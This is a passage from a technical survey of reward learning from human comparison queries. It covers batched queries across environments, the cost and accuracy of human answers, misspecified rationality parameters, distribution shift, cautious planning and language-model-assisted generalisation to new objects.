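If the batch contains $n$ environments and the person picks candidate $a_i$ in environment $i$, one round changes the probabilities to

$$P(w\mid a_1,\dots,a_n,Q)\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\phi_{a_i,i})}{\sum_{b\in Q}\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\phi_{b,i})}.$$

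Here $\phi_{b,i}$ is the expected amount of each feature the agent collects when it pursues candidate $b$ in environment $i$. The order of the environments doesn't matter, because the agent multiplies the same terms regardless.

Choosing a query is harder with several environments than with one. Five candidates and ten environments allow almost 10 million patterns of answers, and averaging over all of them for every possible query would be slow. Liampas's program instead predicts the answer in each environment and calculates how much those answers would reduce uncertainty about the intended reward.

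### Counting the answers

Each batch calls for one answer per query per environment, so four batches of five environments, with five queries per batch, require up to 100 answers. Liampas tried three set-ups on a simulated 12-by-12 grid and compared them with asking every query about a single environment. The table shows how many answers each full schedule called for and how many the agent had received when it found the intended reward.

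| Set-up | Answers in full schedule | Answers until success | Queries until success | Different environments until success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 batches of 5 environments, 5 queries each | 100 | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| 11 batches of 5 environments, 1 query each | 55 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 batches of 10 environments, 3 queries each | 120 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Single environment | – | about 50, but never fully | about 50 | 1 |

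Each batch query required more answers, but the agent needed fewer answers in total. The number of different environments, shown in the last column, may explain this. In all three batch set-ups, the agent succeeded after answers about 10 to 15 different environments. In the slowest set-up, the first 25 answers all concerned the same five environments, and the agent succeeded only after one more query about five new ones. Liampas likewise concludes that new environments provide more varied information than further queries about old ones.

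The figure of 50 may make batches look better than they are. Mindermann and colleagues often recovered the intended reward completely with 20 queries about one environment, though on different tasks and with other ways of choosing queries. Liampas used a selection method that needed less computation because the others needed too much. Both sides used it, so the comparison is fair, but a better method might have helped the single environment more.

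It is also unclear how precisely the agent identified the reward. The paper describes the recovery as exact, but Liampas, in a forum post about the project, calls the performance almost optimal after about 30 answers and allows for 15 to 20 answers with batches of ten. The main evidence is that regret in the test environments disappeared, but this can happen while several candidate rewards remain, as long as they lead to the same behaviour. Ten five-way answers could single out one reward from a million only if nearly every answer were as informative as possible.

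In practice, nobody could calculate regret to know when to stop. A person following a fixed schedule would give 100, 55 or 120 answers, depending on the set-up. The set-up that succeeded after the fewest answers had the longest schedule. To benefit from early success, the agent needs a stopping rule, such as the one Bıyık and colleagues propose.

A program that had access to the intended reward supplied all the answers, with occasional errors of the kind included in the agent's model. To give ten answers to a five-way query, a person would have to inspect 50 routes on ten unfamiliar maps.

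### What an answer costs

The time an answer takes can vary a lot. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed people judging whether words are positive or negative. Labelling one word took 4.4 seconds on average. Picking the most positive or most negative word from a set, and labelling it, took 4.0 seconds plus 0.63 seconds for each word in the set. Ranking a set took about 4.4 seconds per word.

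The researchers then simulated how many answers a program would need to classify words with 75% accuracy. The last column shows that number multiplied by the average time per answer.

| Kind of answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one word from four and label it | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed less than half as many answers as picking, but slightly more time. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore recommend choosing queries by the information they provide per second.

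The same reasoning applies to batches. Suppose Alice takes $m$ minutes to get to know a new map and $c$ minutes to compare the candidates' routes on it. By the time the agent succeeds, she has spent $10m+10c$ minutes with the batch of ten, or $m+50c$ with the single environment. The batch is quicker if $m$ is less than about $4.4c$. That is likely on a small grid, where she can take in the map at a glance. It is less certain for a hospital ward or a busy junction, where understanding the situation may take most of her time.

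The number of candidates also affects how much Alice's answers reveal for the time she spends. A query with $k$ candidates provides at most $\log_2 k$ bits, and she has to watch $k$ routes to answer it. The maximum is therefore 0.50 bits per route for two candidates, 0.53 for three and 0.46 for five. If watching routes takes most of her time, five candidates are a poor use of it, but they would be a good use if considering an extra option were as quick as reading an extra word.

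User studies give some idea of how many answers people will provide. Tung and colleagues asked each participant for 36 answers and left other methods out of the study to avoid tiring them. Merker and colleagues asked for 80, ten for each of two tasks under each of four conditions. Each answer was a choice between two trajectories. Merker and colleagues also compared their participants' reported workload with that of an earlier group who had guided a robot's arm by hand. Answering queries was much less physically demanding, but excluding physical demand, the difference in workload was small and not statistically significant.

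### One answer for the whole batch

Alice would have much less work if she answered each query only once, by picking the candidate that does best over the whole batch. Liampas decided against this because such an answer is ambiguous. Suppose two candidates produce behaviour that earns the following intended rewards on three maps.

| Candidate | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
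| A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |

The totals are equal, so if Alice judges by the total, she can only pick at random. Answering for each map separately is easy, because A is clearly better on the first map and B on the other two. With $\beta=1$, she gives exactly those three answers about 90% of the time.

Suppose the agent also considers a second intended reward, under which the two rows of the table are swapped. The totals are still equal, so a single answer can't help the agent decide between the two rewards. Separate answers let it decide, because under the second reward Alice would answer A, B, B only about 6 times in a million.

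Alice also has to decide what "best over the whole batch" means. If A earned 12 on the first map, it would have the higher total, but Alice could reasonably pick B because B would still be better on two of the three maps and have the better worst result. An agent that assumes she compares totals would treat this choice as a mistake she makes 12% of the time, and would shift its beliefs away from her actual reward.

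Liampas tried a version with single answers, using measures such as the sum of rewards over all the environments, but the agent stayed uncertain about the reward. This is puzzling because He and Dragan also summed reward over several environments to interpret joint revisions, and that worked in simulation.

Liampas's simulated person had to choose from five candidates, each of which may do badly on some of the maps, so the answer may be a compromise. By contrast, He and Dragan let the designer write any weights, and they assume that some weights work in every environment, so the designer doesn't have to sacrifice one environment for another.

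A freely written reward function can also convey much more than a choice from five options. In He and Dragan's simulations, the proxy approached the intended reward so quickly as environments were added that the simulated designer no longer made realistic errors. They restored the errors by dividing the designer's $\beta$ by the number of environments.

He and Dragan added environments one at a time, choosing each for its information gain, whereas each of Liampas's answers covered a whole batch from the start. Within a batch, differences between the candidates on some maps could cancel differences on others, as they do in the table.

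However, these differences explain slow learning better than they explain complete failure. Adding up the reward from several maps is mathematically the same as asking about one large environment in which the agent crosses all of them in turn. Liampas's agent did learn from a single environment, but it took about 50 answers. If Alice answers each query once, the three batch schedules give the agent only 20, 11 and 12 answers. If the single-answer version ran on similar schedules, it may have stopped too early. Neither paper tests these explanations, so Liampas's result is weak evidence that single answers can't work, though their ambiguity is still a good reason to avoid them.

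### People designing for one environment at a time

Ratner and colleagues tested people on a related task, writing reward functions instead of choosing between them. Participants used sliders to set the reward weights for several environments. In the independent condition, they wrote a separate reward function for each environment, and the researchers combined these into one posterior. In the joint condition, they had to find a single reward function that worked in every environment.

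In the first study, 30 participants worked with five grid maps, none of which contained every type of terrain. In the second, 60 participants set four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a table while keeping a suitable distance from a person and a vase. Across the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found it much easier. On the grid maps, their average rating for speed and ease rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

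Independent design might have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers used inference to interpret the independently designed reward functions but initially took the joint ones literally. They therefore applied the same kind of inference to the joint ones, which reduced the regret from joint design, but independent design still did significantly better. In the first study, every participant did the independent condition first, which probably put it at a slight disadvantage because they had less practice. The second study varied the order.

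In further experiments on the grid maps, Ratner and colleagues varied how many of the five terrain types appeared on each map. Independent design's advantage over joint design was largest when a map contained three or four. With only two, the trade-offs were easy in either condition, and with all five, participants had to consider every weight on every map, just as in joint design.

Another experiment varied how many different weightings produced the desired route on a map. Participants finished faster when many weightings worked, because one was easier to find. But maps with few suitable weightings led to lower regret, since a weighting that works on such a map is more likely to be close to the intended one. An environment that is easy to design for may therefore provide little information about the intended weighting.

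The researchers also tried three, seven and nine environments. Independent design still led to lower regret and participants still found it easier, but it was significantly faster only in the original experiment with five environments. With three environments, a joint reward function isn't very hard to find, and with seven or nine, designing a separate reward for each one takes more time in total. Over all the follow-up experiments, independent design reduced time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6%, about half and two thirds of the original reductions, respectively.

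The improvement in quality is likely to carry over to comparison queries better than the saving in time will. Joint design is slow because the designer keeps going back and forth between environments adjusting the reward, while someone answering a comparison query only chooses from a list. For a batch of ten environments, Alice has to give ten separate answers instead of one joint answer, which may well take longer even if each is easier. The participants also saw the exact route that the robot was supposed to take. Alice would have to decide for herself which behaviour is best on each map, and these studies don't measure how long that takes.

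### Answers that contradict each other

Combining separate answers also has a weakness. Suppose Alice minds Rob crossing a wet lawn but hardly minds him crossing a dry one, and Rob has no feature for wetness. In one batch, she sends him on a long detour around a wet lawn but straight across a dry lawn, where the detour would be short. The table shows how Rob might interpret these answers if he initially considers three possible penalties for grass equally likely.

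| Penalty for grass | Chance of her answer on the wet lawn | Chance of her answer on the dry lawn | Rob's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| High | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Rob becomes fairly confident in a medium penalty, which is wrong for both lawns. Another pair of answers like these raises his confidence to 98%.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, analyse this problem for an agent that has learned two conflicting reward functions, for example one from what Alice says and one from what she does. They point out that when the model of the person is wrong, every candidate reward function may make at least one of the observations very unlikely, and the combined result can then be confident but meaningless.

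They argue that the agent should become less certain when its sources conflict. If one source suggests that Alice cares mostly about a flight's price and the other suggests that she cares mostly about its length, the agent should consider both possibilities and the compromises between them, and ask her before it books. But a wider range of possible rewards gives the agent less guidance on what to do in the meantime.

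Separate answers at least let the designer detect such conflicts. A medium penalty, Rob's best explanation, gives Alice's two answers a combined probability of only 9%, lower than the 25% that random answering would give if each query had two options. Separate answers also show whether unlikely answers keep occurring on wet lawns, a pattern that a single answer for the whole batch would have hidden. A few unlikely answers might be mistakes, but that pattern would give the designer a good reason to look for a missing feature.

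### Choosing the size of a batch

Liampas suggests setting the batch size according to the available computation and how many answers people can provide. A large batch needs fewer rounds of planning and retraining, but the agent has to commit to a query before it receives any of the answers. Merker and colleagues instead updated the robot's beliefs after every answer and used those beliefs to choose the next query.

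A batch of maps fixed in advance can reveal much less than the same number chosen one at a time. Suppose Rob needs to learn only the penalty for grass, and each map offers one detour around it. If Alice never errs, each answer shows whether the penalty is above or below the level that makes the detour worthwhile. With ten maps fixed in advance, her answers place the penalty in one of 11 ranges. If Rob can choose each map after hearing the previous answer, he can halve the remaining range every time, so ten answers distinguish 1,024 ranges. With 20 unknown weights, the batch's disadvantage is smaller at first, because different maps can provide information about different weights.

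This suggests starting with a large batch and making later ones smaller. Mindermann and colleagues found that choosing queries carefully matters more later in a session, so the agent then benefits more from getting each answer before choosing its next query. The environments in the first batch should also differ from each other, and one query about each is probably a better use of Alice's time than five queries about each of a few.

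That advice suits a designer who can collect environments before the agent is in use. When the environments come from the agent's actual work, as Liampas intends, an agent with a batch size of ten acts in ten environments before it receives its first answer. A cautious planner can limit the harm, but it gives the agent no information about what Alice wants. If a mistake would be serious, the designer should start with a batch of one or two environments, despite the extra computation, then use larger batches for routine work where waiting for an answer does little damage.

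## How accurately people answer comparison queries

Liampas's agent found the intended reward after 10 to 30 answers, but the answers came from a program that already knew that reward. Mindermann and colleagues also used a program to answer the queries, and both papers note that this differs from asking a person. A human designer can't answer as the program did because, as Liampas points out, she doesn't know her true reward function. Mindermann and colleagues left for later studies the questions of how accurately designers answer each kind of query and whether they choose better from a small set of candidates than from a large one.

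Alice can read the candidates' weights and predict how an agent would behave under each, or she can watch the behaviour. Either way, she may have to weigh several differences at once. One route might be shorter but cross more grass and pass closer to a neighbour's dog, and she may never have thought about the dog. Liampas suggests an interface that draws the routes, highlights the steps where they diverge, and points out aspects of the environment that explain the difference, including ones the reward functions ignore.

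### Error rates in user studies

People do poorly when they have to judge reward functions from the weights alone. In a 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, in the grid with food and water that Booth and colleagues had used. The practitioners then chose which of two reward functions matched the expert's preferences. A choice counted as a success if agents trained with that function did better than agents trained with the other. When participants saw only the reward functions, they succeeded 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. In another condition, they were also given a score for how well each function agreed with the expert's ranking, which left them little to compare themselves. Taking longer didn't help much, since six people spent more time without the score than with it and still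 did worse.

Watching behaviour should be easier. Mindermann and colleagues expect Alice to answer small queries almost optimally, because she can inspect what every candidate does. The best available check is a study by Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which asked ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning to judge short clips of a simulated one-legged robot. They were given a simple rule that the robot that moved further to the right was better, and if they were roughly tied, the higher one was better. Even so, 12.8% of the participants' answers to pairs of clips contradicted the task's reward.

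The same people also used an interface that sorted all the clips into groups and let them compare two groups at a time. Their error rate was 10.8%, and they produced 86.7% more preferences in the same 21 minutes. Kompatscher and colleagues suggest that judging several similar clips together evens out misperceptions of any one of them. However, the program records each judgement about two groups as several preferences, one for each clip in the larger group, so participants didn't make 86.7% more judgements. If Alice misjudges two groups of eight, she adds several wrong preferences at once, and an agent that treated them as independent answers would become far too confident. The robots trained through the group interface did better in seven of ten sessions, but the sample was too small to claim a significant difference. Participants also found this interface harder to use.

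In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had people compare two ways a simulated car might drive and then name the feature most responsible for their preference, such as speed or distance to other cars. The agent modeled people as more likely to name a feature if it has a large weight and the two trajectories differ a lot on it. Every trajectory in the study was optimal under some reward function, so participants were in effect comparing reward functions, which makes the study unusually close to the method of Mindermann and colleagues.

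Ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the added question, and the agent learned one reward from each set. The students then watched the car drive under both rewards in ten scenes set aside for testing, and they preferred the behaviour learned with the added question 74% of the time. This measures only how the two rewards compare with each other. Both formats had the same number of comparisons, but the added question required two answers to each, so giving both formats the same amount of time might have been fairer.

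In a pilot with a few users, Basu and colleagues estimated how reliably people answered. The rationality parameter $\beta$ was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with the feature question. With these values, people would pick a trajectory that is better by half a unit 69% and 94% of the time, respectively. The difference surprised the researchers. One likely reason is that when their method was going to include a feature question, it chose pairs that differed on only a few features, which are easier to compare. Participants also felt that naming a feature helped them to compare. Accuracy therefore depends partly on the question, and an agent that uses one value of $\beta$ for every format will give some answers too much or too little weight.

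### Answers that look like mistakes

For *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) collected 400 answers from five volunteers who compared pairs of clips of a robot arm opening a window. The volunteers had a description of the task and a short practice round. The screen displayed each clip's total under the benchmark's reward, as a reference for close cases. Yet in comparisons like the one shown in the paper, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total. Cao and colleagues explain that a motion can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. The example shows that people depart from the benchmark's reward, but Cao and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

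Whether such an answer is a mistake depends on whose reward the robot is supposed to learn. The volunteers were wrong if the goal is to learn the benchmark's reward, but if the goal is a robot that opens windows the way people want, the benchmark's reward is a proxy and the volunteers found a flaw in it. Error rates like the 12.8% above are ambiguous in the same way, but less so, because those participants had an explicit rule to follow.

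A third explanation is that the volunteers were judging what would happen after the clip. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, a clip lasted 50 steps, while the whole task took 500. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people naturally judge an unfinished trajectory by where it seems to be going. For example, someone comparing two fragments of a chess game will prefer the one that leaves the player in a stronger position, even though neither fragment contains a win.

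Suppose Alice wants Rob to reach a treasure quickly. Reaching it gives a reward of 10, each step gives −1, and Rob is five steps away. In clip A he takes one step in the wrong direction, and in clip B he takes two steps towards the treasure. The reward within the clips is −1 for A and −2 for B, so an agent that counts only this reward predicts that Alice will prefer A. But Alice also counts what she expects to happen after each clip. Rob would need six more steps after A and three after B, so to her A is worth −1 + 4 = 3 and B is worth −2 + 7 = 5. With $\beta=1$ she picks B 88% of the time, and the agent may conclude that she likes the squares Rob crossed in B.

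Alice's expectations can also be wrong. Suppose she believes that the map wraps around, so that a step to the left brings Rob out on the right, one step from the treasure. Clip A is then worth −1 + 9 = 8 to her, and she picks it. One existing model of choice scores each action by how much worse it is than the best available one. An agent that uses this model and knows that the map doesn't wrap around would assume that Alice knows this too. It would then wrongly infer that something on the left is valuable to her.

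Marklund and Van Roy propose that the agent learn two things from the answers, the reward $r$ and Alice's own estimate $V$ of what will follow from the state where a clip ends. The score of a clip with $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T).$$

$V$ doesn't need to be accurate, because the agent uses it only to explain Alice's answers and then plans with $r$ alone. If Alice doesn't look ahead at all, $V$ is zero everywhere and the formula reduces to the reward within the clip. Any pair of $r$ and $V$ that reproduces all her preferences between clips provably contains a reward that ranks complete futures as she does. The proof assumes that she imagines every clip continuing according to the same rules and expects no clip to have permanent effects on the distant future. The second assumption is doubtful for clips in which a robot breaks itself or something else.

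Learning $V$ as well as $r$ takes many answers. The researchers simulated two people with the same goal on a grid of 25 squares, one of whom believed the map wrapped around. The agent recovered the shared reward from either person, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. It learned faster when both clips ended on the same square, because Alice's expectations are then the same for both and cancel out. A designer can use pairs like this without adopting the new model. If the task has an end, reward-function queries can avoid most of the problem by showing each behaviour until the task is finished.

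### When the agent expects too few mistakes

Suppose an agent considers two candidate rewards equally likely. It shows Alice two routes, and each candidate favours a different route by 1 unit. Alice's real $\beta$ is 1, so she picks the better route 73% of the time. The agent assumes her $\beta$ is 5, which would make her right 99.3% of the time. The table shows what happens if she makes a mistake on the first question.

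| | Agent assumes $\beta=1$ | Agent assumes $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the right candidate before the answer | 50% | 50% |
| Belief in the right candidate after the mistake | 27% | 0.7% |
| Information gain from asking before the mistake | 0.16 bits | 0.94 bits |
| Information gain from asking again | 0.13 bits | 0.04 bits |

One correct answer to the same question would cancel the wrong one, but the overconfident agent has little reason to ask again and may act on the wrong reward indefinitely. Even three answers are a weak safeguard, because Alice gets at least two wrong 18% of the time, which leaves the agent at least 99.3% sure of the wrong candidate.

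Underestimating $\beta$ does less harm. If Alice's real $\beta$ is 5 and the agent assumes 1, it needs five correct answers to become as confident as it should be after one. Mindermann and colleagues warn that a low value is inefficient and a high one can lead to overfitting, and they advise tuning $\beta$ to data from the application. A designer who is unsure should therefore choose a value on the low side. Basu and colleagues did this for their feature questions, assuming 2.5 when their pilot suggested 3.8. When simulated answers to these questions were noisier than the agent assumed, performance didn't fall much, and even with random answers the agent did about as well as with comparisons alone. The simulated comparisons contained no errors, so these results don't show how well the method handles mistakes in comparisons.

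The exponential formula implies that people make nearly all their errors in close comparisons, so no value of $\beta$ is right if they also make mistakes on obvious ones. If one option is better by 10 units, even $\beta=1$ implies only one mistake in about 22,000 answers, so an accidental answer would count as overwhelming evidence that the worse option is better. A designer can limit this effect by assuming that a fixed share of answers is random. If that share is 10%, no single answer between two options can shift the odds by more than a factor of 19.

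Cao and colleagues simulated both kinds of error on a task where a robot arm presses a button. When errors followed the exponential formula, a standard method succeeded 72% of the time. When a program reversed 10% of the answers, however obvious they were, another standard method succeeded 16% of the time, and with 15% reversed, only 2%. The first figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two because the methods and the length of training differed. Their own method, which adds a learned correction to a simple hand-written reward, succeeded 99% of the time with 10% of answers reversed and 46% with 15% reversed. This helps only if someone can write a useful starting reward, although the method also worked with a deliberately reversed one in some tests. Participants in the study by Kompatscher and colleagues also had error rates between 10% and 15%, yet many of their robots learned to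 move forward, so it probably matters a great deal which questions people get wrong.

Another option is a learning rule that doesn't need $\beta$. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) train a reward function to agree with as many answers as possible. In the idealised version of their rule, every answer counts equally, however large the difference between the options. They prove that errors then don't change which reward functions score best in the long run, provided that some candidate fits all the correct answers and that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong, even if the error rate varies between questions. But the rule produces a single reward function, not a posterior, so a risk-averse planner couldn't tell which of the function's weights are guesses. It also discards the information in error rates about how much more Alice values one option than another.

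A more realistic model of the person doesn't always improve learning. Basu and colleagues found that letting simulated users skip a feature question when they were unsure helped the agent learn. But when the researchers also added skips to the agent's model of the user, the probability it assigned to the true reward after 40 questions fell from 0.016 to 0.003. They suspect that volume removal, the rule for selecting questions, worked badly with the more detailed model.

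### Preferences that form during the questions

All these models assume that Alice has a preference before she is asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often build their preferences while they answer, and that the form of the question influences the result. In a well-known example, people choose a gamble with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but put a higher price on the second. Neither answer is obviously a mistake, but no single set of values explains both.

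If Alice's preferences form in this way, the agent's choice of questions can affect the reward it infers. Asking her to compare routes by how close they pass to a dog may make the dog matter more to her in later answers. The risk is greatest with unfamiliar options, which an agent searching for informative environments will tend to produce. Bayesian updating would still narrow the agent's posterior, but a different order of questions might have narrowed it around a different reward.

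Mindermann and colleagues don't address this objection directly, but their design suggests a reply. They hold that people evaluate behaviour much better than they design rewards, and they made sure that Alice could answer every query by looking at trajectories. She only needs a stable judgement about whether the 6-dollar flight is better than the 8-dollar one, not an opinion about how much weight red-eyes should get in general. Basu and colleagues describe an earlier finding that supports this. People thought they wanted an autonomous car that drove the way they did, but when they judged concrete driving behaviour, they preferred a more defensive car.

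The reply is convincing for familiar choices like flights. It is weaker when the agent acts in new environments, because it then depends on one set of weights determining all of Alice's judgements. She could give a stable answer about every map she sees even if no such weights exist. A designer can check for stability by repeating some questions later in the session, in a different order or alongside other candidates. Careless mistakes should change the repeated answers in both directions, whereas a preference that is still forming should shift them mostly one way. If the answers do shift mostly one way, it makes sense to discard the early ones and recompute the posterior from the later ones, which Alice has had more time to think about.

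### Where the goal came from

Most user studies can't show how well people work out their own preferences, because the researchers told participants what to prefer. The table includes studies from earlier sections.

| Study | What participants did | Where the goal came from |
|---|---|---|
| Muslimani and colleagues, 2025 | Chose between reward functions | A ranking computed from the task's score and presented as an expert's |
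| Muslimani and colleagues, 2026 | Set eight weights | One researcher's choices between 15 pairs of clips |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Compared clips or groups of clips | An instruction with a tie-breaker |
| Cao and colleagues | Compared clips | A task description and a displayed score |
| Ratner and colleagues | Wrote reward functions | The route the robot was supposed to take |
| Tung and colleagues | Compared trajectories | Preferences assigned by the researchers |
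| He and Dragan | Wrote reward functions for driving | The experts' own judgement |
| Basu and colleagues | Compared ways of driving | The participants' own taste |

Researchers have to supply the goal to know which answers are wrong. But Alice has to work out her preference as well as express it, so the error rates in these studies are probably too low for her, except where participants misunderstood the goal they were given.

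The experts in He and Dragan's study pursued their own idea of good driving, but the researchers judged the results mainly by preset rules. Basu and colleagues came closer to measuring what matters to a user, because the people who answered the questions also judged the resulting behaviour. Their test could only show which of two learned rewards a participant preferred, and both might have been poor. Adding a third option to each test scene, such as a trajectory the participant had adjusted by hand until satisfied, would indicate how far the preferred reward was from what that person wanted.

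## Testing the learned reward in environments unlike those asked about

A reward learned from comparisons may work in one kind of new environment and fail in another. Suppose Alice has answered Rob's questions about maps of grass and dirt. The next map may have the same grass and dirt in different places. It may be a familiar map after rain, when a step onto wet grass sometimes carries Rob one cell further than he intended. Or it may contain a terrain that wasn't on the earlier maps, such as lava.

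On the rearranged map, Rob needs only the learned weights, provided they are accurate. An error of 0.2 in the penalty for grass matters little on a route that crosses one cell of grass, but it adds up to 10 on a route that crosses 50. After rain, Rob also needs to know how Alice values outcomes that used to be rare, and her answers about dry maps may fit several values equally well. Her answers contain nothing about lava, so Rob needs another source of information about it.

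*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides such changes more finely. A change may affect where the agent starts, what it observes, how its body carries out its chosen actions, what those actions do, or how the environment calculates reward. In the benchmarks and grid experiments compared in the paper, the ranking of learning methods depended on which part changed, and no method was best under every change. Testing under one kind of change therefore gives only weak evidence about performance under the others.

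### Features that appear late

Liampas tested the batch method on new features, using six batches of five environments with two queries per batch. In the first batch, most features were zero in every cell. Each later batch let another group of features vary. The agent's behaviour in the test environments became optimal after about 40 of the planned 60 answers. When all the features were available from the start, it had needed at most 30.

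The speed is surprising because after 40 answers the agent had finished only four batches of ten, and the last groups of features had not yet appeared. If the test environments contained those features, the agent was handling them correctly without having asked about them, possibly because they made little difference to the best routes.

Another possible explanation is that the agent chose from a fixed list of complete reward functions. Suppose the list holds a million random candidates, each with whole-number weights from −9 to 9. Six weights can take 47 million combinations, so an agent that knows six weights exactly can usually rule out all but one candidate. That candidate also has a weight for lava, which is correct because the intended reward is on the list. A real person's opinion of grass and dirt doesn't reveal her opinion of lava this way. Repeating the experiment with a prior that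 treats the weights as independent would show whether the list provided this shortcut.

The features were also new only in a limited sense. Every candidate reward already had a weight for each of them, and every cell had a value for each, initially zero. The experiment tests features that appear late, in new arrangements of the grid, but not features that nobody had thought of, since a designer has to think of lava before reserving a weight for it. The robot's moves had the same effects throughout.

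### The price of caution

While the agent was still learning, Liampas had it plan cautiously, using either the worst-case rule or the variance penalty. The planner applied these rules to individual cells rather than whole routes. Liampas tried two settings of each rule, and subtracting the variance with a weight of 1 gave the best combination of reward and certainty.

In the new-feature test, the cautious routes had almost half the variance of the ordinary ones when the agent was very uncertain. This variance measures how much the candidate rewards disagree about a route, so halving it doesn't mean accidents halve. A hazard the agent has no feature for adds nothing to the variance.

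The cautious routes also earned much less reward. The robot sometimes stayed close to its starting point and ignored the goal, a failure that Liampas calls "blindness to success". This loss disappeared abruptly when the ordinary planner's behaviour became optimal, so caution reduced reward only while it could also offer protection.

Some of the loss may come from scoring each cell separately. Suppose one candidate reward gives −10 for grass and +1 for gravel, and another swaps the two values. A route with one cell of each earns −9 under both candidates. The worst-case rule gives the route −20 because it uses the lowest candidate reward for each cell, even though no candidate gives −10 for both.

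Subtracting the variance cell by cell has the opposite fault, because it subtracts too little. If a route crosses ten cells of the same unknown material, they will all turn out good or all bad. When the variance of each cell's reward is 1, the variance of the route's total reward is 100, but the planner subtracts only 10. Scoring whole routes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did, avoids both problems.

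Liampas also warns that a planner that penalizes variance too heavily may choose an action that is certain to be harmful. With a penalty coefficient of 100, an action with an average reward of 10 and a variance of 0.2 scores −10, so the planner would choose an action that is certain to earn −5 over it.

### Guessing the purpose behind a demonstration

A robot that encounters an unfamiliar object could use a language model's general knowledge to decide how to treat it. The method in *GIFT* does this for robots that learn a reward from demonstrations:

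1. A language model, GPT-4o, receives descriptions of the trajectories a person preferred and of default trajectories in the same scenes. It suggests a purpose that would explain the difference, such as packing art supplies.
2. It names the property that makes objects similar for that purpose.
3. It matches each new object to one from training, or labels it a "distractor", meaning that it is irrelevant.
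4. The robot applies its old reward function as if each new object were the one it matches.

Suppose Alice has shown the robot that she wants a paintbrush in her bag, and the new scene contains modelling clay and a toothbrush. Comparing the objects' names would match the toothbrush to the paintbrush. But if the purpose is to pack art supplies, the language model matches the clay to the paintbrush. If packing the paintbrush earned a reward of 5, packing the clay now does too.

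The researchers tested this with a simulated robot arm on four tasks, using more than 50 objects, with different objects for training and testing. They measured how often the reward function picked the trajectory the person would prefer. The method did 20% better than the next best one at packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and 7% better at carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by name, or with the same language model but without inferring a purpose. The method also favoured the right objects on a real arm in two of the tasks. These experiments test unseen objects and new layouts, but not environments where actions have different effects.

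The robot has no answer from Alice about clay, so it guesses her purpose and then guesses whether clay serves it. A demonstration with only a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", and under the second purpose clay is a distractor. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's choice between broad and narrow purposes is unpredictable, and that the method doesn't abstain when the inference is uncertain.

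The learned reward may be wrong even when the purpose is correct. An open pot of ink is an art supply, so it would earn as much as the paintbrush, even though it could ruin everything else in the bag. An object labelled a distractor counts as irrelevant, so a new hazard with that label would carry no penalty, like lava with a weight of zero.

The researchers prove a limit on the error from matching objects, but this error is the difference between the new score and the score the old reward function would have given the unfamiliar object directly. They point out that the old function's score may be arbitrary, so the proof doesn't limit how far the new score is from what Alice wants. In the simulations, the researchers also decided which objects served each purpose. The language model needed to match their idea of an art supply, whereas Alice might have her own reasons for leaving clay at home.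 Using the guess to choose the next question would be safer, and the researchers suggest further queries to the user as future work.

### Asking for the reason

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) instead gets more information from the person with a method called ReCouPLe, which adds a short reason to each trajectory comparison, such as "because the cube is larger". Basu and colleagues also asked people which feature mattered most, but their participants chose from features the agent already had. ReCouPLe's reasons are in ordinary language, and a network has to learn which aspects of a trajectory they refer to.

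The network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for the task and the reason. ReCouPLe splits each trajectory's numbers into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder. Training fits the reward from the first part to the person's choice and penalizes any difference in reward between the remainders of the two trajectories being compared.

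For example, suppose each cube is represented by two numbers, and its reward is their sum. The first number lies in the direction of "larger", and the second happens to represent redness. In training, the large cube is red and has the numbers (2, 3), while the small cube is blue and has (1, 0), so the large cube gets the higher reward, 5 compared with 1. If the colours swap, the large blue cube has (2, 0) and the small red one has (1, 3), so the small cube gets the higher reward, 4 compared with 2. The penalty on the original pair is the squared difference between the second numbers, $(3-0)^2=9$. Training reduces this penalty by removing redness from the second number, after which the large cube gets the higher reward whatever its colour.

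Hwang and colleagues tested the method by making this swap for a simulated robot that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in training and blue in the test. The table shows how often the learned reward ranked the right trajectory higher after the swap. The figures with reasons are for the stricter of two versions of the method.

| Training | Learning from numerical states | Learning from camera images |
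|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54% | 17% |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 60% | 17% |
| Two tasks, with reasons | 82% | 71% |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 71% | 53% |
| Four tasks, with reasons | 77% | 96% |

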